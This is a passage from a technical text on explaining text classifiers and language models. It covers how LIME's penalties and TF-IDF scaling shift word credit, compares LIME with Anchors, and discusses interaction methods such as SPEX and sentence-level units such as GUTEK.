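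If TF-IDF weights are not normalised and LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, the word's weight is either $m_jv_j$ or 0, which is its presence multiplied by a constant. A surrogate that uses presence can therefore make exactly the same predictions as one that uses TF-IDF, and each word's coefficients in the two surrogates differ only by that constant factor. This holds for any model f, including a language model that doesn't use TF-IDF, but not if the surrogate is fitted with a penalty on its coefficients.

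### What a penalty does to small values

The ridge penalty adds up squared coefficients, and a word with a small value needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect on the prediction. To change the score by 0.1, "sublime" needs a coefficient of 0.36 and "good" needs one of 1.18. The square of the second is about 11 times as large, so the penalty shrinks the coefficient for "good" more.

If the norm is treated as fixed, the share of a coefficient that survives is roughly

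$$\frac{S\phi_j^2}{S\phi_j^2+\rho}$$

where ρ is the strength of the penalty (a new letter, because λ now denotes the model's weights) and S measures how much independent variation in the word's presence the perturbed texts contain. With 5,000 perturbed texts of a long document and LIME's default width, S is about 400. At the default penalty of 1, "sublime" keeps 97% of its coefficient and "good" keeps 74%. The ratio of their contributions rises from 3.3 to 4.3, although f is the same. With present-or-absent features, both words have the value 1 and keep more than 99%, which is why Mardaoui and Garreau could ignore the penalty.

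A lasso penalty, which adds the absolute values of the coefficients instead, has a harsher effect because it can set some of them to exactly zero. The amount it subtracts from a coefficient is inversely proportional to the square of the word's value, so a lasso that subtracts 0.1 from the coefficient of "sublime" would subtract 1.1 from that of "good". Since the coefficient of "good" was only 1, it becomes zero and the word disappears from the explanation.

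Words with large values benefit. These are often rare words, but they can also be common words that the text repeats. A simple remedy is to divide each feature by its value in the original text before fitting. Every feature then equals 1 in the original text, the penalty applies equally to all of them, and the coefficients can be compared directly as credit. For TF-IDF without normalisation, this division turns the features back into indicators of presence and absence.

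### Presence and counts

Counts raise the same question of units, and a second question as well. The table compares a model that only checks for the word "good" with one that counts it, for a text where the word occurs three times. The coefficients shown are those obtained when all versions of the text are weighted equally.

| What f does | Presence, occurrences removed together | Count, removed together | Count, removed separately |
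|---|---|---|---|
| returns 1 if "good" occurs at all | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| counts how often "good" occurs | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When all three occurrences of "good" are removed together, the count is either 3 or 0. Count and presence then contain the same information, and the coefficient for presence is 3 times the coefficient for the count. The perturbed texts can't show whether one "good" would have been enough.

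Removing occurrences separately does test this. The count is then the right feature for the counting model, which it fits exactly. For the model that only checks for the word, a reader would take the coefficient of 0.25 to mean that each "good" adds a quarter of a point, but the output changes only when the last one is removed. The surrogate explains only 43% of the variance, which reveals the mismatch. A feature for "at least one occurrence left" would explain all of it.

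A model that uses normalised TF-IDF falls between these two. In the review above, tripling "good" multiplied its value by slightly less than 3, because the repetition also increased the norm. Each further repetition adds less, and the value cannot exceed 1. A count is a good feature for such a model when the word makes up a small part of the text's weight.

### LIME and Anchors on the same TF-IDF models

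Anchors, the rule-based method, looks for the smallest set of words such that f predicts the original label for at least 95% of perturbed texts containing the set. To make those texts, it independently replaces each occurrence of a word outside the set with a placeholder, with probability one half. For a TF-IDF model, this is equivalent to deleting the word, because the placeholder is not in the vocabulary and has no weight.

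*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applies LIME and Anchors to models whose workings are known. It uses restaurant, Yelp and IMDB reviews and explains only positive predictions. When a model just checks for "good", both methods pick out "good". They disagree on a model that returns 1 if the review contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each of them positive credit, with the most for "good", while Anchors returns only "good", as it does for the simpler model. A reader who relied on Anchors therefore could not tell the two models apart.

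For a model that requires both "very" and "good", Anchors returned both words when the review contained "very" four times, but usually dropped "very" when it appeared five times. This happens because of the 95% threshold. At least one of four occurrences survives random replacement 93.75% of the time, compared with 96.9% for five, so with five occurrences Anchors can meet the threshold without including "very". LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so it still gave the two words equal credit.

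The experiments also included logistic models on TF-IDF values. In one, "good" had a coefficient (λ) of 5, "love" had −1 and all other words had 0. LIME gave both "good" and "love" nonzero weights, while Anchors returned only "good". In another, "good" had a coefficient of 10 and the other words had small random coefficients. Anchors again returned only "good", while LIME gave "good" a large weight and the other words small ones.

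To compare the methods over whole test sets, Lopardo and Garreau ranked the words of each review by their true contributions $\lambda_j\phi_j$ in a logistic model. They took as many top words as the anchor contained and measured the overlap between this list and the words each method chose, dividing the number of words in both lists by the number in either. An overlap of 1 means the lists contain the same words.

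| Reviews | Overlap, LIME | Overlap, Anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 3.83 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 33.87 |

This measure favours LIME because LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to $\lambda_j\phi_j$, by the 1.36 result. Anchors searches for a sufficient set of words, which need not be the words with the largest contributions. Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge this difference.

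Anchors still does poorly on a fairer comparison. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) proved that for linear TF-IDF models, an idealised version of Anchors that checks every possible set adds words roughly in order of $\lambda_jv_j$, the model's weight times the IDF, without the number of occurrences. In the review with one "sublime" and three "good", this product is 3.3 times as large for "sublime" as for "good", so "sublime" still comes first, while LIME gives the two words nearly equal credit. When they compared the real software's anchors with this order, the average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB, hardly better than in the other comparison.

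Much of the mismatch seems to come from cases where f is very confident, because many small sets are then sufficient and the software picks one more or less at random. For reviews that the model gave a probability below 0.75, the overlap rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. An anchor for a confident prediction is therefore a poor guide to which words the model weighted most, even if its rule is true.

### Whether credit for a rare word informs the reader

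On one view, the explanation should show the large bar for "sublime". The model multiplies by the IDF, so the word added more to the score than "good" did, and an explanation that hid this would be wrong about f. Seeing the weights also lets readers notice when the model relies on a word that ought not to matter. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) recommends LIME for probing classifiers built on TF-IDF or bags of words, partly because it can expose their biases. In its example, the word for "incompetent" had the highest positive weight in a comment that the classifier labelled offensive, which is a sensible reason for the label. If the top word had been the name of a city, the explanation would have been just as useful, because it would have shown a possible bias.

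The opposing view is that the bar mostly describes the reference collection. Nothing in the review makes "sublime" 3.3 times as important as "good". If 499 of the 999 reviews had contained "sublime", both words would have received equal credit for the same sentence and the same λ. The model's λ is also less trustworthy for a rare word. If half of all reviews are positive, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the nine containing a given word will all have the same label. Among 5,000 words that rare, about 20 would look like perfect predictors by chance. Even a word with no association with the label can get credit, because a model may use it to cancel noise in other features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) lists LIME among the methods that can give such "suppressor" variables nonzero importance.

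Both views can be right, because the credit correctly describes what f did with this text but is weak evidence that the word means anything outside the training data. The IDF doesn't resolve this either, since training can offset it. Without normalisation or a penalty, a model could halve a word's λ whenever its IDF doubled and return the same scores. Training with a penalty favours words with large values, as it does in the surrogate, so part of a rare word's credit may come from how the developers scaled the features.

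Printing the document frequency next to each bar would help readers see how many examples of a word the model had to learn from. The label "Sublime, +0.38, in 9 of 999 reviews" shows that it had only nine, and takes up little more space than the bar alone.

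## N-grams and credit for word combinations

Single-word features explain only half the variance of the "not good" model. Adding the bigram "not good" as a third feature explains the rest. The perturbations still remove single words, so the four perturbed texts stay the same and only the surrogate's inputs change.

The bigram feature is 1 if "not good" occurs in the perturbed text and 0 otherwise. The two words are neighbours in the original, and deletion can't put anything between them, so the bigram occurs exactly when both words remain. Its value is therefore the product of the two presence switches, gn, and the surrogate becomes

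$$\beta_0+\beta_g\,g+\beta_n\,n+\beta_{gn}\,gn$$

The four outputs determine the four coefficients. f returns 0 for the empty text, so the intercept is 0. It returns +1 for "good" alone and 0 for "not" alone, so their coefficients are 1 and 0. For the full text, 0 + 1 + 0 plus the bigram's coefficient must equal −1, so that coefficient is −2. The result is the model's own formula, g − 2gn, and R² rises from 0.5 to 1.

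The kernel width no longer matters either. For the variant g − 1.8gn, the sign of the coefficient for "good" previously depended on the width. The coefficients are now +1, 0 and −1.8 at any width, because the fit is exact and there are no errors for the kernel to weight.

### Reading overlapping credit

The three features overlap, since "good" is both a feature and half of the bigram. A reader can predict a text's score by adding up the coefficients of all its features, and the effect of deleting a word by adding up the coefficients of the features that contain it and reversing the sign. For "good", these coefficients are +1 and −2, which add up to −1, so deleting it from "not good" raises the score by 1. Someone who sees only "good +1" would expect the score to fall by 1, but the +1 is the effect of "good" in texts without "not".

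Coloured highlights make this harder, because each word can have only one colour. If a tool colours each word by the sum of the features that contain it, "good" gets −1 and "not" gets −2. The tool has counted the bigram twice, so the words total −3 for a text that scores −1. If the tool splits the bigram's −2 equally between its two words, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −1. These add up to the correct score, but they are the coefficients of the single-word surrogate, so the reader no longer sees the interaction.

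Overlap can also give a word the wrong sign when the surrogate's features include only parts of the combination that f uses. For example, the three-word rule returns 1 only when all three words are present. The table shows the best fits to this rule when all eight versions of the three-word text have equal weight.

| Explanation features | Each word | Each pair | All three | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
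| single words | 0.25 | | | 0.43 |
| words and pairs | −0.25 | 0.5 | | 0.86 |
| words, pairs and the triple | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding one of these words to a text never lowers this model's output. Yet with pairs as features, each individual word gets a negative coefficient, which offsets the credit that pairs get when the third word is missing. The fit is twice as good as with single words alone, but the word coefficients are more misleading when read without the pair coefficients.

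### The number of features and the penalty

A text of 100 distinct words has 99 bigrams, so including them about doubles the number of features. Allowing any two words to form a pair, adjacent or not, gives 4,950 pairs. With the 100 words and the intercept, the surrogate then has 5,051 coefficients, more than LIME's 5,000 default samples can determine without a penalty. Triples would add another 161,700. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out an exhaustive search.

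Computing time also grows. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, state that the time for an ordinary least-squares fit with all combinations of up to k features scales as $mn^{2k}$, where m is the number of samples and n the number of features. For pairs, doubling the length of the text makes the fit take 16 times as long, even with the same number of samples. Short units also overlap heavily. ELI5's character mode uses runs of two to five characters as features, so the word "good" alone contains six of them.

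When overlapping features always appear and disappear together in the perturbed texts, the penalty determines how they share the credit. Suppose a method treats "not good" as a single unit and always removes both words together. f then returns −1 when both words are present and 0 when both are gone, and the columns for "not", "good" and "not good" are identical. Any three coefficients that add up to −1 fit equally well. A ridge penalty chooses the split with the smallest sum of squares, which is −1/3 for each. "Good" therefore looks negative, although f returns +1 for "good" alone. A lasso penalty doesn't select a single split, because the absolute values add up to 1 for every split without a positive coefficient. Which of these splits appears in the explanation depends on the fitting software.

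A milder version of this happens even when the method removes the words separately. The bigram is correlated with both of its words, since it can't occur without them. Suppose there are 20 perturbed texts, the number that LIME-LLM uses, with five copies of each version of "not good". LIME's default ridge penalty then changes the coefficients as follows.

| Fit | "good" | "not" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
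| no penalty | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| default ridge penalty, 20 perturbed texts | +0.46 | −0.38 | −1.09 |

The penalty has moved some of the bigram's credit to "not", which has no effect on its own in this model. With 5,000 perturbed texts the bigram keeps −1.99, so this shift matters mainly for methods that can make only a few queries.

### Neighbours that deletion creates

Deleting a word joins the words on either side of it. For example, deleting "very" from "not very good" creates the bigram "not good". The word-order model from earlier scores "good" as +1, but as −1 directly after "not". It wrongly scores "not very good" as +1 because "very" separates "not" from "good". When LIME deletes "very", the score drops to −1.

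If all eight versions of the phrase are weighted equally, a single-word surrogate gives "good" +0.5, "very" +0.5 and "not" −0.5. But deleting "not" from the original phrase doesn't change the model's output, which is +1 for both "not very good" and "very good". The −0.5 comes entirely from the perturbed text "not good", which the reviewer didn't write. A developer who saw that weight would think "not" had lowered the model's score for the original phrase, when the model's mistake was that it didn't.

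A surrogate can avoid this error by counting all the bigrams in each perturbed text, including those absent from the original. The feature "not good" then appears only when "very" is missing, and the fit is exact, with +1 for "good" and −2 for "not good". The original doesn't contain "not good", so it correctly gets only the +1. ELI5's default bigram counts work this way. ELI5's tutorial *Black box text classifiers* includes a perturbed text that begins "As my kidney", three words that are not neighbours in the original.

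The drawback is that deletion can turn any two words of a text into neighbours, so a text of 100 distinct words again has up to 4,950 bigrams. Most of them are rare. Under LIME's sampling, two words with one word between them become neighbours in about one in 12 perturbed texts, and two words with ten words between them in about one in 860. Only about six of 5,000 perturbed texts would contain the second bigram, too few for a reliable coefficient. Replacing deleted words with a placeholder stops the remaining words from becoming new neighbours, but it gives f a token it may handle oddly.

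### Sampling runs of words

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduces LIMSSE, which takes runs of one to six consecutive words from the text and queries f with each run alone. It draws 3,000 runs, choosing the length and starting point at random, and fits a linear model to the results. Adjacent words in a run are also adjacent in the original, so LIMSSE never creates a new bigram. For "not very good" and the model that misses the negation, it correctly gives "good" +1 and the other two words 0.

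Although LIMSSE samples runs of words, its explanation features are single words, one per position, so it can't represent the interaction in the toy model. If runs of one and two words are equally common, the surrogate gives "not" a weight of −0.8 and "good" a weight of +0.2, and predicts −0.6 for "not good" instead of −1.

Poerner and colleagues tested LIMSSE in two ways, neither of which required asking people which words mattered. For the first test, they shuffled sentences from many Yelp reviews (two labels) or newsgroup posts (20 labels), joined ten at a time into a hybrid document and had a network classify it. An explanation counted as correct if its top word came from a document whose true label matched the network's prediction. The second test used networks that predict whether the next verb in a sentence will be singular or plural. An explanation was correct if its top word was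 the verb's subject, which can be many words away from the verb.

The table compares LIMSSE with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. LRP and DeepLIFT pass the network's score back through its layers to the input words, so unlike LIMSSE they need access to the network's inner workings. Each range covers the networks tested, and the agreement results are for correct predictions.

| Test | LIMSSE | LRP | DeepLIFT | Simple baseline |
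|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Yelp reviews | 91–94% | 84–92% | 85–94% | 66–70% (random word) |
| Hybrid newsgroup posts | 83–89% | 79–89% | 78–89% | 19–22% (random word) |
| Subject of the verb | 62–67% | 86–91% | 85–91% | 66–67% (last word) |

LIMSSE did best in most of the hybrid document tests. The two exceptions were on Yelp, where DeepLIFT was one point ahead for one network and a gradient-based method did best for another. On verb agreement, LIMSSE did no better than always choosing the word before the verb. Poerner and colleagues had expected this, since a run of at most six words can't reveal a dependency that spans more. In one of their examples, LIMSSE marked any singular noun, whatever its role in the sentence.

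The table shows results for LIMSSE fitted to the network's raw class scores. When it was given only the predicted label for each run, its accuracy on both kinds of hybrid document fell to 78–84%. The tests did not include ordinary LIME, so they can't show that sampling runs is better than deleting scattered words. The networks were recurrent and convolutional, from before transformers became standard, so the ranking may not hold for a current language model.

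### Interactions between distant words

In "not a good film", "not" and "good" interact without being neighbours, and in a long document the words that interact may be paragraphs apart. Shapley interaction indices can give credit to any group of words, adjacent or not. They extend the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in f when the word joins a set of other words from the text, with every set size counting equally. For two words i and j and a set T of other words that are present, the interaction is

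$$\Delta_{ij}f(T)=f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)$$

This is the effect of adding both words minus the effects of adding each separately. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets T of other words, again giving each set size the same total weight. The Banzhaf index instead gives each set the same weight, so most of the weight falls on sets containing about half of the other words. The toy model has no other words, so both indices equal −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2, the coefficient of the bigram.

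Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compared several such indices on a film review that ends with the words "completely blown away", which a model rated positive with probability 0.994. Two of the older indices ranked the pair "blown, away" first, scoring it about 0.32 and 0.35. Faith-Shap, which chooses its scores to fit f as closely as possible, ranked the single word "remember" first with 0.34, followed by "blown, away" with 0.29. "Blown" also scored 0.15 on its own and occurred in three other pairs among the top 15 entries. All the entries with "blown" add up to 0.29, about twice the score for the word alone.

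One of those pairs, "remember, blown", has a score of −0.16, although neither word seems to weaken the other. This is possibly because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.5, and two words each add 3 to its logit, the value it converts to a probability. Either word alone raises the probability to 0.95, and both together raise it to 0.998. The interaction is 0.998 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.5, or about −0.4, even though the two words contribute independently to the logit. So if f returns probabilities, a pair in a confident prediction may have a negative score only because either word alone already brings the probability close to 1.

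These indices require a score for every combination up to some size, which is practical only for short texts. SPEX (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is designed for inputs of up to about 1,000 words and relies on most combinations having almost no effect on a language model's output. In one of the paper's examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" each positive credit, while SPEX identifies the pair.

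SPEX codes a word as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is missing, instead of 1 or 0. In ±1 coding, the toy model is −0.5n − 0.5gn, and "good" has no term of its own. This formula and the 1/0 formula both reproduce f exactly. A single word's coefficient is its effect when the other word is missing in 1/0 coding, and half its average effect in ±1 coding. The ±1 coding is also less sensitive to noise. If each of the four outputs is off by up to e, the bigram's coefficient can be off by 4e in 1/0 coding, which adds and subtracts all four outputs, but by at most e in ±1 coding, which divides the total by four. For a combination of three words, the maximum error in 1/0 coding is 8e.

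To find the important combinations without trying them all, SPEX borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy transmissions:

1. It masks words in patterns that sort the possible combinations into groups, so that most groups contain at most one with a large effect.
2. It repeats the queries with systematic changes to the masks. Each change flips the sign of a combination's contribution or leaves it alone, depending on which words the combination contains.
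3. It reads the sequence of signs as a garbled message, decodes it to find the words, and estimates the size of the effect.
4. It subtracts the effects it has found and searches the remainder until it can't decode any more.

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine GPT-4o mini's answers to a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model gave the wrong answer about whether to pull the lever 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, both occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. A bigram could not have captured this interaction because it covers only two adjacent words.

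For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative credit to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which says that the reader hasn't stretched yet. When Kang and colleagues removed that sentence, the model's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. This supports the explanation better than a good fit would, because they tested its implication directly on the model.

### How much fit interactions add

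Kang and colleagues also measured how well different surrogates predicted the outputs of DistilBERT, a small transformer, on film reviews with random words masked. The middle column of the table shows results for a surrogate that uses all single words and all pairs of words, adjacent or not. A dash means computing it was not feasible.

| Words in the review | R², single words (LIME) | R², words and pairs | R², SPEX |
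|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |

Pairs account for most of the gain in short reviews. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding pairs raises R² from 0.67 to 0.90, and the larger combinations in SPEX add only 0.03. These figures don't show how well adjacent bigrams alone would do, but bigrams are a subset of all pairs, so the middle column is roughly an upper limit for them.

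Question answering was harder to fit. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, R² for passages of 32 to 63 words was 0.29 with single words, 0.53 with pairs and 0.58 with SPEX. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the features were whole sentences. Searching for a few important combinations has no advantage when it is feasible to fit them all, and SPEX did slightly worse on HotpotQA than a surrogate with all pairs, at 0.57 against 0.59 for inputs of 32 to 63 sentences.

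The R² that Kang and colleagues call "faithfulness" measures how well the surrogate fits f on texts that have lost about half of their words, not how well it describes f close to the original text. The comparison is still fair to single words, because a surrogate fitted with equal weight on all masks did no better than LIME, which gives more weight to nearby texts. Shapley values for single words did far worse, with an R² of −17 for the longest reviews, because they are meant to add up to the score of the full text rather than to predict the scores of masked texts. DistilBERT's output here was a logit, so the gains are not a side effect of probabilities levelling off near 1.

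Pairs also helped in other comparisons. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) found that pairs improved the fit markedly over Shapley values across several applications. Pairs were not enough where larger combinations dominated, as with the three-word rule.

In the tests above, SPEX used 35,328 queries for a review of 216 to 466 words, about seven times LIME's default. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reached the same fit with about a tenth as many. They noticed that important combinations tend to contain smaller important ones. In film reviews and image captions, dropping one word or image patch from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees, which split the data on one feature after another, are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them on the masked texts and extracts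 the interactions from the trees.

Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX fitted the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso on single features. With more queries, the lasso's fit levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving, so more samples would not have closed the gap. ProxySPEX was also better at finding the words whose removal changed the output most, which was measured on f itself rather than on the surrogate. But it needed about 200 terms to keep its fit, whereas LIME displays ten words by default, so choosing which terms to show becomes a separate decision. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to interpret than credit for single features. They also found that the trees do poorly when a combination matters but none of its parts do.

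ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, extracts exact Shapley and Banzhaf interactions from such trees much faster. It can also estimate and correct the trees' errors, but they advise this mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, because for larger combinations the noise in the correction grows quickly with input length. Across 54 datasets, including text, ProxySHAP estimated the true interaction values more accurately than ProxySPEX. Thies and colleagues also tried a linear model with products of presence switches as features, the same kind of surrogate that handled "not good". It was competitive with the trees and sometimes beat them, but became impractical with many features or large combinations. A linear surrogate with all pairs may therefore be enough for a sentence or a short review.

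## Phrases and sentences as single units

A method can also treat "not good" as one unit, removing both words or neither. The toy model then receives only two texts, and it returns −1 for the original and 0 for the empty text. The surrogate therefore has an intercept of 0 and a coefficient of −1 for the phrase, which is the effect of the whole phrase. When the method removed the words separately, the bigram "not good" had a coefficient of −2, which measured only the interaction, so a reader had to add the +1 for "good" to get the same total.

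The single number does not show how the two words produce the effect. A model that subtracts 1 for "not" and ignores "good" would get the same −1, and so would a model that subtracts half a point for each word. The perturbed texts always keep or remove both words together, so the data cannot distinguish these models. The fit is perfect whatever f does with the two words, so an R² of 1 here does not make this surrogate better than the single-word one, which has an R² of 0.5.

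In a longer text, larger units leave the surrogate fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of queries, and they make the perturbed texts look more like ordinary writing. If "not very good" is one unit, LIME cannot delete "very" alone and produce "not good", as it did earlier. Deleting a unit can still make words adjacent that were apart in the original, but only at the edges of units. If the units are whole sentences, a full stop separates those words.

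### Direct and summed scores

A method can score a phrase in two ways. It can remove the phrase as a unit and fit one coefficient for it, which gives a direct score, or it can score the words separately and add the results, which gives a summed score. For "not good", the single-word coefficients were 0 and −1, so both scores are −1.

The direct and summed scores can differ for longer phrases. Suppose f returns 1 if all three words of a phrase in a long text are present, and 0 otherwise. The direct score is 1 at any kernel width, because f depends only on whether the whole phrase is present. The Shapley value of each word is 1/3, so the summed score is also 1. With a wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's result gives each word 0.3, for a sum of 0.9. If the method instead keeps each word with probability 1/2 and weights all perturbed texts equally, each word gets 0.25 and the sum is 0.75.

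| Words in the phrase | Direct | Summed Shapley values | Summed LIME, wide kernel | Summed LIME, default width | Summed, each word kept by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

When coin flips decide which words to keep, a word changes the output only if all the other words of the phrase are present, which quickly becomes rare as the phrase gets longer. For a ten-word phrase the summed score is 0.02, even though f depends only on that phrase. With a wide kernel it is 0.45. At LIME's default width, the sums for phrases of two to four words exceed 1, because texts close to the original get more weight, and in those texts removing a word is more likely to lower f by 1. In the extreme case, where the method deletes one word at a time from the original, each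 word of a three-word phrase scores 1 and the sum is 3.

All the methods agree when f adds up a separate contribution from each word. If words in the phrase interact only in pairs, the sums still match the direct score, except at LIME's default width. If three or more words interact together, only the sum of the Shapley values matches, and only if the phrase doesn't interact with the words around it.

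When a method scores units directly, a unit's credit depends partly on where the text is cut, because each unit counts once however many words it has. Suppose f returns 1 only if "not", "worth" and "watching" are all present, and the method cuts the text into "not worth" and "watching". Neither unit has any effect without the other, so each gets a direct Shapley value of 0.5. Summing the Shapley values of the individual words instead gives 2/3 for "not worth" and 1/3 for "watching". If the cut comes one word earlier, "not" and "worth watching" each get a direct value of 0.5.

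Summed scores also accumulate noise. If a sentence has 27 words and each coefficient has an independent sampling error of about 0.02, the error of the sum is about 0.1. The direct score is usually better for judging whether a sentence mattered, since it comes from comparing texts with and without that sentence. Summing makes sense when only word scores are available, or when the reader also wants to see the words.

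### Words and sentences in BERT classifiers

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, argue that sentences are better units than words for explaining classifiers built on BERT, a language model that represents each word based on its context. They cite concurrent work by Zafar and colleagues, which found sentence explanations more robust than word explanations.

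The first reason to treat phrases and sentences as single units is that deleting individual words produces unnatural texts. A classifier could judge the sentiment of every natural text correctly but give the opposite answer when a text has no verb. If an explanation method deletes "was" from "The food was nice", the classifier gives the wrong answer, and this affects the explanation even though the classifier would never make that mistake on natural text.

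To measure the problem, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and deleted either one random sentence or the same number of words chosen at random. They then compared BERT's embeddings of the altered and original passages using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. The distance was 8.6 for deleted words and 4.1 for deleted sentences.

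A second experiment is easier to interpret than those distances, which have no natural scale. Rychener and colleagues deleted five words or one sentence from texts and trained a random forest to tell the altered texts from the originals by their embeddings. They tried four language models on text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, the *New York Times* and Reddit. The table gives the random forest's accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing.

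| Language model | Five words deleted | One sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79–81% | 57–59% |
| DistilBERT | 78–79% | 56–57% |
| ELECTRA | 91–92% | 60–61% |
| RoBERTa | 86–87% | 70–76% |

The Wikipedia passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, or 27 words per sentence. Deleting a sentence removed about five times as much text as deleting five words, but was harder to detect. RoBERTa is a partial exception, since its sentence deletions remained fairly easy to detect. These results don't directly show that a classifier's answers get worse on the altered texts, which Rychener and colleagues infer from other research on how neural networks handle unfamiliar inputs.

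Their second reason is the number of possible perturbed texts. Keeping or deleting each of 137.7 words gives about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ combinations, compared with about 34 for 5.1 sentences. Twenty queries would cover 58% of the sentence combinations and essentially none of the word combinations. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because fitting a linear surrogate takes several perturbed texts per coefficient, not every combination. Twenty queries are still far too few for a hundred word coefficients, but they can be enough for five sentence coefficients.

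GUTEK splits a text into sentences, deletes as few of them at a time as possible, and fits an ordinary linear regression without distance weights. For a text of five sentences, ten samples cover every single-sentence deletion and up to half of the two-sentence deletions.

They tested GUTEK on QUACKIE, a benchmark they had built from question-answering datasets. The classifier receives a question and a passage and decides whether the passage answers the question. The correct explanation is the sentence that contains the answer, so nobody has to label important words by hand. For methods that score words, a sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores. The table gives the overlap between the sentences a method selected and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the benchmark's two classifiers.

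| Method | Samples | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK, sentences | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
| GUTEK, sentences | 100 | 91.38 | 90.53 |
| LIME, summed words | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME, summed words | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |
| SHAP, summed words | 100 | 54.85 | 65.92 |
| Saliency, summed words | – | 74.74 | 91.12 |
| Random | – | 24.64 | 25.38 |

GUTEK with ten samples beat LIME with a hundred by a wide margin, and the results were similar on a measure of how highly each method ranked the correct sentence. On a third measure, how far the correct sentence's score stands out from the rest, GUTEK was level with LIME for the first classifier and slightly behind for the second.

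The small sample sizes put LIME at a disadvantage. Ten samples give it far fewer perturbed texts than words, and a hundred still give it fewer than one per word in an average passage. Rychener and colleagues also ran LIME with 1,000 samples on a random subset and report that GUTEK still did better, so sample size probably doesn't fully explain GUTEK's advantage. They report no run with LIME's default of 5,000. GUTEK also stays much closer to the original text than LIME does, so the two methods differ in more than their units. Running LIME's sampler on sentences would have shown how much of the gain comes from the units alone.

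A more basic objection is that the benchmark's correct answer is a sentence, which is what GUTEK produces. A word-based method must first sum its word scores into sentence scores, and it gets no credit for finding the right words within the sentence. This probably explains only part of LIME's deficit, because Saliency, which scores words by the model's gradients, is summed the same way and does as well as GUTEK on the second classifier.

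The benchmark also assumes that f relied on the sentence with the answer. If f instead outputs yes because the passage repeats names from the question, a faithful explanation would lose points.

Rychener and colleagues concede that sentences are not always the best choice. They suggest paragraphs for very long texts whose sentences depend on each other. For short texts such as tweets, they say words may be preferable because they depend less on each other. The words in "not good" do depend on each other, however. A simpler reason to use words is that a one-sentence tweet would have only one unit, so the explanation could only attribute the prediction to the whole tweet.

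Their example of a negative film review shows what a sentence adds for the reader. LIME's top word was "worst", with a weight of 0.13. GUTEK's top sentence, with a weight of −0.17, calls one character "one of the worst villains", so the reader learns that the complaint was about a villain and not the screenplay. But the classifier f was a random forest trained on TF-IDF values. If those values were for single words, f could not determine what "worst" referred to, so the added context tells the reader more about the review than about f.

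### Cutting sentences into phrases

Phrases are a compromise between words and sentences, but someone has to decide where they begin and end. If "not a good film" is split after "not", the toy model gives −1 to "not" and 0 to "a good film". These are the same scores as with single words, because the interaction between "not" and "good" crosses the phrase boundary.

Mihaila and colleagues list PR-LIME (2025) among the extensions of LIME that improve the coherence of phrases. They object that masking whole phrases typically requires extra linguistic resources and still perturbs the text only by deletion.

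*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses phrases as one of several levels. Its framework, MExGen, explains text generated by a language model, such as a summary or an answer based on a passage. A surrogate needs a number to predict, so MExGen first converts each output into one. If the model's token probabilities are available, the number is the average log probability of the original output. Otherwise, it measures how similar the new output is to the original.

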